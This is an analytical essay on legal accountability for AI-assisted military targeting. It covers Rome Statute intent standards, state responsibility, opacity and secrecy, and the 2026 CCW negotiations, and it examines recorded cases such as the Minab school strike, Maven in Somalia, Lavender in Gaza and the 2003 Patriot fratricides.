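An army can break the law without any of its members committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". To commit the war crime of attacking civilians, a person must intentionally direct an attack against them. An officer who attacks a bus carrying civilians because she honestly believes it is a missile launcher has not done this, even if her mistake was careless.

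Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness should be enough. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. In 2007 ICC judges accepted a version of this standard, *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who is aware of a risk and reconciles himself to it. Other ICC judges rejected it in 2009, and in 2014 the court's appeals judges required "virtual certainty" about the result. The Yugoslav tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

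Kwik and Van Engers think that even the *dolus eventualis* standard will fail if users know nothing about how a system works. That seems too generous to users, because an officer who knows that nobody has tested a classifier is aware of a serious risk. Under the stricter ICC standard, however, her ignorance would protect her, because she could not be virtually certain of any outcome.

If the officer knows that 3 per cent of the system's flags are wrong, she can be almost certain that she will hit the wrong vehicle at least once in 200 strikes. A prosecutor might argue that she therefore knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But the crime is directing an attack against civilians, and in each attack she was 97 per cent sure that the target was a launcher. The argument would be much stronger if she knew that nine flags in ten were wrong, because she could then hardly claim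 to have believed any of them. In both cases, her guilt depends on what she knew about the error rate, not on whether anyone could explain it.

The American case *United States v. Coscia* shows how opacity could make intent harder to prove. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel, which misled other traders about demand. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. Kwik and Van Engers cite the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who doubts that prosecutors could have won if Coscia had only told a learning program to maximise profit and it had discovered the trick by itself. Similarly, a commander might tell a system to destroy as many enemy vehicles as possible, without knowing that it had learned to count buses as enemy vehicles. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity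 could protect people from liability by keeping them ignorant. That protection would not last long if survivors' reports reached the commander and she changed nothing.

Prosecutors may also struggle to prove that a person caused the deaths. If wind blows a missile into a block of flats, the person who launched it has still caused the damage, provided a reasonable person could have foreseen it. A court may hesitate to reach the same conclusion about an AI system when nobody knows whether its classifier responded to the road, the weather or an enemy disguise.

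### Commanders who should have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders. They can be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them punished. This standard seems promising for dealing with careless use of AI, because it covers commanders who did not bother to find out.

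Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by their forces. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who honestly mistakes a bus for a launcher has probably not committed one under the Statute. If there was no crime, a commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent it. Article 28 would apply if a subordinate knew that the flagged vehicles were buses and approved the strikes anyway, and the commander ignored it.

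National law can cover some of the careless conduct that the Rome Statute does not. American military law, for example, punishes neglect of duty, and a court in another country might consider a manslaughter charge. These charges fit the bus case better than "attacking civilians" does, but they depend on a state's willingness to prosecute its own soldiers.

### What a state owes without a guilty mind

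A state is responsible under international law if its conduct breaches one of its obligations, usually without proof that any individual had a guilty mind. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation. This rule helps when knowledge is scattered across an organisation. If one patrol reported the problem with buses and another unit kept using the classifier, the state cannot excuse itself by saying that no single officer knew both facts.

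The state must still have breached a rule, however. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target is a breach at all. The four versions of the bus strike described earlier might therefore have different legal results:

| What happened before the strike | War crime under the Rome Statute? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| The army never tested the classifier on local roads | Probably not, unless someone was virtually certain that civilians would die | Probably, if there was time to test it |
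| A staff officer ignored reports about buses | Probably not, though a recklessness standard might cover him | Probably, because the army had the reports |
| The army tested carefully, but an unusual shadow fooled the classifier | No | Probably not, though some lawyers would disagree |
| The manufacturer hid a known fault | Probably not, though its manager could face fraud charges under national law | It depends on what checks the army could have made |

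Even when a state is clearly responsible, the families may have no court that will hear their claim, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts. A state can also pay the families voluntarily without admitting a breach.

### Can opacity itself make an attack unlawful?

Kwik and Van Engers argue that the duties to review weapons, take precautions and investigate violations all assume that people can foresee what a weapon will do, or find out why it did it. If a weapon is fully opaque, many of these duties become difficult or impossible to fulfil. They conclude that "an argument could be made" that a state cannot use such a weapon and fully comply with the law.

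The ICRC takes a firmer line, saying that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". The campaign organisation Article 36 wants the law to require systems to be explicable, which would rule out some kinds of system altogether and give reviewers a standard to apply to the rest.

Wood and others, by contrast, think that well-tested predictability is enough. Kwik and Van Engers partly agree. They don't expect a commander to interpret an algorithm in the field, and they think it would probably be enough for her to know how inputs affect outputs. But they want engineers to interpret the algorithm earlier, during design and testing.

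The ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict *and* explain, but it is unclear whether the ban covers a weapon that fails any one of these tests or only a weapon that fails all three. For example, a classifier with a long and excellent record on one road may be predictable there although nobody can explain it. If failing one test is enough, the ban might cover almost every weapon that selects targets with a large neural network, whereas if a weapon must fail all three, it would cover only those that also behave unpredictably.

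The ICRC's list of what a user should understand includes the weapon's sensors, its target profile, its likely errors and how it reacts to enemy deception. None of these requires the user to understand a network's individual weights. But when the target profile is itself a trained network, nobody can write down what it contains, so tests have to replace a description.

The main weakness of relying on tests alone, according to Boothby, is that a system may have given the right answers for the wrong reasons, which may later produce a disastrous answer. He thinks testers will need a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, but nobody can be sure of having such a list for a large network. Test results therefore support a prediction well if the army uses the weapon in conditions very like those of the tests. They support it less well as conditions change, and without an explanation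 it is hard to know how much less. On the most defensible reading of the present law, opacity does not by itself make a weapon unlawful, but it can leave a commander without the grounds she needs to use it in a particular place.

### Secrecy on top of opacity

Most of these duties would be easier to enforce if outsiders could see whether armies were fulfilling them. But states do not have to publish their weapons reviews, and they classify many details of military AI. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the result a "double black box" because nobody can fully explain the algorithm and the public cannot see inside the government agency that uses it. Secrecy, which Burrell lists as one cause of opacity, is therefore especially hard to remove in the military.

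*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how opacity affects the people who are supposed to check the government. After a drone strike, observers may be unable to tell whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried it out. If an algorithm was involved, they may also not know whether the mistake came from the training data, the contractor or the operator. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". Courts hear few such cases and tend to defer to the executive. Members of Congress often struggle to get access to secret programmes and then to understand the technology.

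Deeks also argues that AI moves power from lawyers to engineers inside government. A lawyer can ask a human analyst what she considered, but it is harder to find out which factors affected an algorithm's output. An engineer might set the bus classifier to count any score above 0.7 as a detection. That threshold affects how much doubt the officer sees, but the engineer may never have heard of Article 50. Deeks wants lawyers, ethicists and military operators to work closely with the engineers while they build and test these systems.

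Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that armies lack much of the outside feedback that companies get. If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, the company may face a lawsuit, bad publicity and a regulator. In a passage quoted by Daily Planet, Sullivan points out that competition between states rewards early use, that other people often bear the consequences of experiments, and that secrecy limits scrutiny. The bus passengers are not the army's customers and cannot switch to a competitor. He concludes that governments need to impose constraints "upstream", while engineers are still designing a system, because there may be little correction later.

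Armies get some feedback on a weapon that misses enemy launchers, because the soldiers who depend on it will complain. But they learn much less from a strike on a bus if they record the bus as a destroyed launcher and keep the file secret.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. According to Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, details about a system could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with it. If the army announced that its classifier relied on dirt roads, launcher crews would drive on asphalt. Marijan distinguishes *internal* transparency, which gives an army's own operators the information they need, from *external* transparency towards other states and the public. States are much more willing to provide internal transparency. For external transparency, Marijan recommends aiming for "translucency", in which governments share some information, such as how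 they test their systems. States have exchanged figures on nuclear weapons in this way. An army could likewise disclose how many buses it had tested its classifier on without disclosing which ones the classifier had misidentified.

### Meaningful human control

Many diplomats and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that the NGO Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. They use it to counter the idea that anyone who presses a button is in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and her own responsibility for its effects.

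The bus strike may fail the first condition even though the officer approved it. She wanted to hit launchers, but the classifier was responding to dirt roads. Opacity makes such a mismatch hard to notice, because the classifier usually gives the answer she wants.

The United States prefers the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", set out in its Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and review of many autonomous weapons by senior officials before development and again before use. It also calls for the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but it does not require anyone to explain each output. Under this policy, a person can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon, even if she cannot control it afterwards.

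Sullivan found that official policy had been moving away from explainability. NATO's first AI strategy listed "Explainability and Traceability" among its principles. The revised strategy reaffirmed those principles but set no goals for explainability. A 2023 declaration on military AI, adopted by the United States and other countries, did not mention explainability. It called for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation. An inspector could use these to examine how engineers built the classifier, but would not learn why it flagged the bus.

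The ICRC, by contrast, wants new binding rules. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. They would allow others, but limit their targets and where, for how long and at what scale they are used. The ICRC points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before they were widely used.

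### The negotiations of 2026

States have discussed these proposals for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In July 2026 a group of government experts had a draft that came close to the ICRC's position. According to the ICRC, it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC objected that the draft contained no ban on weapons that target people.

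In August the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for binding rules "with even greater urgency" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). But *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report that the experts adopted in September as heavily watered down.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November, and a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, describes how the text changed during the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

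Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but a single objection can block a decision. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Three days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

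## What do recorded military cases show about where accountability fails?

The bus strike is fictional, so we know exactly what the classifier did, who filed the warnings and who removed a page. Investigators of a real strike must rely on rubble, satellite pictures and whatever officials choose to tell them. The most thoroughly documented recent case is an attack on an Iranian school, in which American targeting software reportedly played a part.

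### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, started telephoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026) reviewed dozens of sources and found that at least two missiles hit the school soon afterwards, at about 11.20. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit them there.

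The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. According to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, the attack also hit at least six buildings in the base. Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) describes the attack as a precision airstrike on the military complex.

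Early reports put the number of dead as high as 175. Later counts are lower and close together:

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | – |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

Airwars includes a death in its minimum only if it can confirm the death independently of the government's list, so the figure of 157 does not depend on trusting Iranian officials.

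The physical evidence points to the United States. Munitions experts identified fragments at the school as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base while smoke was already rising near the school.

Public information was enough to identify the building as a school. It had once belonged to the base, and an AP analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places it within the same outer wall. But a Washington Post analysis, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that it had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

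### What unnamed officials say went wrong

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of the cause come from anonymous sources. In March, some told The New York Times that officers at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Bloomberg later spoke to people involved in the internal review, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. They said military records still listed the site as a Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked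 this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but that is not a finding of the inquiry.

Other sources add details that would shift the blame. Three people told CNN that the software used to develop targets had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*, a news report posted by LampLighter (2026), mentions unconnected intelligence systems and an analyst's remark that others missed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that staff reportedly put hundreds of new locations on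 potential target lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was among them.

All of these accounts could be true, but they make different people responsible. If an analyst noted that the building was now a school and the note never reached the targeting database, the people who ran the two systems are most responsible. If a warning appeared on a screen and an officer dismissed it, the officer is most responsible, along with any superior who told him to hurry. If nobody was left to look for schools, whoever cut the staff is partly responsible.

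The claim about old data is the best supported, since several news organisations reported it and it fits the building's history. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven has less evidence, and people inside a review may have reasons to blame software or the colleagues who used it. The underlying mistake also did not require AI. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, and called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

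### What the United States has admitted

President Trump said in March that Iran had hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, came closer to an admission in May, when he told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike". But he did not accept responsibility, and he also described the school as "an active IRGC base". He may have meant the neighbouring compound. If he meant the school, he was repeating the error in the database eleven weeks after the children were killed.

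In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). For Minab, the mission named the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss the mission as Tehran's advocate. Reasonable grounds are much less than a criminal court would need, and CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. A prosecutor would have to answer the defence that officers honestly believed they were attacking a Guard building. The warnings CNN described would be crucial evidence, because an officer who saw one could not claim he had no reason to doubt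 the record.

Outsiders have had little success getting that evidence. The outside investigation that Cooper ordered began in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked for its findings in July. CNN found that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. Late that month, the Pentagon still had not announced a release date.

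Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures anyway and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could work well if the new software examines recent images, since detecting a playground would have been a reason to flag the target. But if it checks targets against the same old records, it will confirm the same mistakes. The public cannot tell which check Central Command has introduced.

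### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous in general. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for a pattern in Airwars's records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson had reported that Project Maven, the programme behind the later Maven Smart System, brought image-recognition software to an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row is derived from them.

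| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

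Chance may explain part of the higher rate. The published fractions roughly correspond to civilian harm in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones. With those counts, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets. But the rules for strikes were also loosened. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The government also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The new designation came nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven already includes some strikes under looser rules. Comparing the periods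 before and after Maven cannot separate the effects of the software from those of the rule changes.

To do that, Shabibi would have needed to know which strikes used Maven, but that information is classified. The article also cites Manson's finding that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. The figure may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

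A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures don't support this claim for the early models, but they don't refute it either, since nobody knows how many civilians the same strikes would have killed without the software.

Shabibi describes one strike in which Maven's part is known. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second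 review. Maven's role was not public until Manson's book came out in 2026, so for about seven years neither Barakat nor any journalist knew to ask about it.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The software used in Minab reportedly recommended a place, but Israel's army has reportedly also used software to recommend people as targets. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. They said that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings.

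According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check of several hundred names found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in its training data, which included civil defence workers. If so, the 90 per cent figure may be too high, depending on who the checkers counted as a militant.

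The army denied most of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because a program that compares sources can also produce a score. The main disagreement is about what analysts did with the program's output, and only the army has the records that could settle it.

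Some later evidence supports the officers on a different point. They had said that early in the war, commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said it had followed the law.

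In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The army said the figures were wrong. Even if they are right, they do not show how many of the other people died because of a mistaken score. Some may have been fighters whom the army had never listed, and many more may have died in strikes on men it had identified correctly.

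### Patriot missiles in 2003

All of these problems can arise without modern machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while following rules that engineers had written. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody died.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. The classification rule was broad because it was meant to cover every such missile in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's electronic identification had probably failed. The crew's communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not check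 with headquarters, and they had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution. But the system was in auto-fire mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready, so the officer had in effect ordered it to fire without meaning to.

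### Sorting the failures

The table separates the kinds of failure that each case involved. Entries marked with an asterisk rest on unnamed sources.

| Case | Unexplained model behaviour | Secrecy | Bad data | Lack of time | Unclear authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | None reported | Inquiry unpublished | Old record of a Guard site* | Lists made in minutes; warnings skipped* | Unclear who had to check for civilians* |
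| Somalia | Unknown | Use of AI classified | Unknown | Unknown | Approval moved down the ranks |
| Barisha | None reported; the vehicle was real | Maven's role unknown until 2026 | Unknown | A raid was under way | None; the ground commander called in the attack |
| Gaza | Scores that officers could not explain* | Army holds the records | Loose labels in training* | About 20 seconds a name* | Army and officers disagree about who judged each target |
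| Tornado | None; a written rule was too broad | Little; the board published its findings | Failed identification signal | About a minute | Crew cut off from headquarters |
| F/A-18 | False missile track | Little | False missile track | Very little | "Ready" had the effect of "fire" |

Unexplained model behaviour has the fewest confirmed entries, partly because it is harder to find than failures that leave visible evidence, such as a playground that a journalist can photograph. Secrecy also hides evidence of the other failures, so the row of unknowns for Somalia doesn't show that the models there behaved well.

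### Where an explanation would have mattered

On the reported facts, explaining Maven's internal calculations would not have saved the children in Minab. Its record listed the school as a Guard facility, so even a program that anyone could read would have recommended the site. Staff needed to know where the record came from and how old it was. If CNN's sources are right, they were already ignoring the system's warnings about this and would have ignored a better explanation too.

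Minab could still turn out to be a case of opacity. Maven can analyse images as well as records, and nobody has said publicly whether a model was used to analyse recent pictures of the school. If one was and it failed to detect the playground, investigators would need to find out why, and some of the blame might shift to the people who tested the model. The officers who approved an old target without checking it would still be accountable for that.

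In Barisha, an explanation of the detector's output would not have helped, because the detector had correctly found a vehicle and the commander needed to know who was inside. The detector's role would matter in assigning blame only if someone had treated Maven's detection of the vehicle as evidence that the men were hostile, and no published account establishes that anyone did.

Engineers could read the Patriot's classification rule, so the system was opaque only to the people who operated it. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had learned in training, weeks earlier, that a friendly aircraft descending towards its base can look like an anti-radiation missile, they might have held fire for a few more seconds. They would have had to read an explanation on the screen while handling everything else in that minute. In the F/A-18 case, the officer most needed to know which mode the system was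 in, which requires a clear display rather than an explanation of the system's reasoning.

Of the recorded cases, Gaza is the one where an explanation would most likely have changed who died. An officer who saw that a man's score was based mainly on a phone that had recently changed hands could have rejected the name, provided he had more than 20 seconds and his superiors wanted him to look. Explanations might also have revealed, before anyone used the list, that the training data included civil defence workers. They would not have changed how many bystanders commanders were willing to kill, because people set that limit. If the army's account is correct, analysts already had the underlying intelligence, so an inquiry would have to establish why they approved the names.

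To choose between these accounts, an inquiry would need the scores, the evidence shown to each analyst and the time of each approval. For Minab, it would need the target list, the log of warnings and the name of whoever dismissed them. For Somalia, it would need a list of the strikes that used Maven, but that would not be enough. If officers used Maven mainly for hard cases, such as vehicles in crowded towns, those strikes could have killed more civilians than the rest even if Maven had made each one safer.
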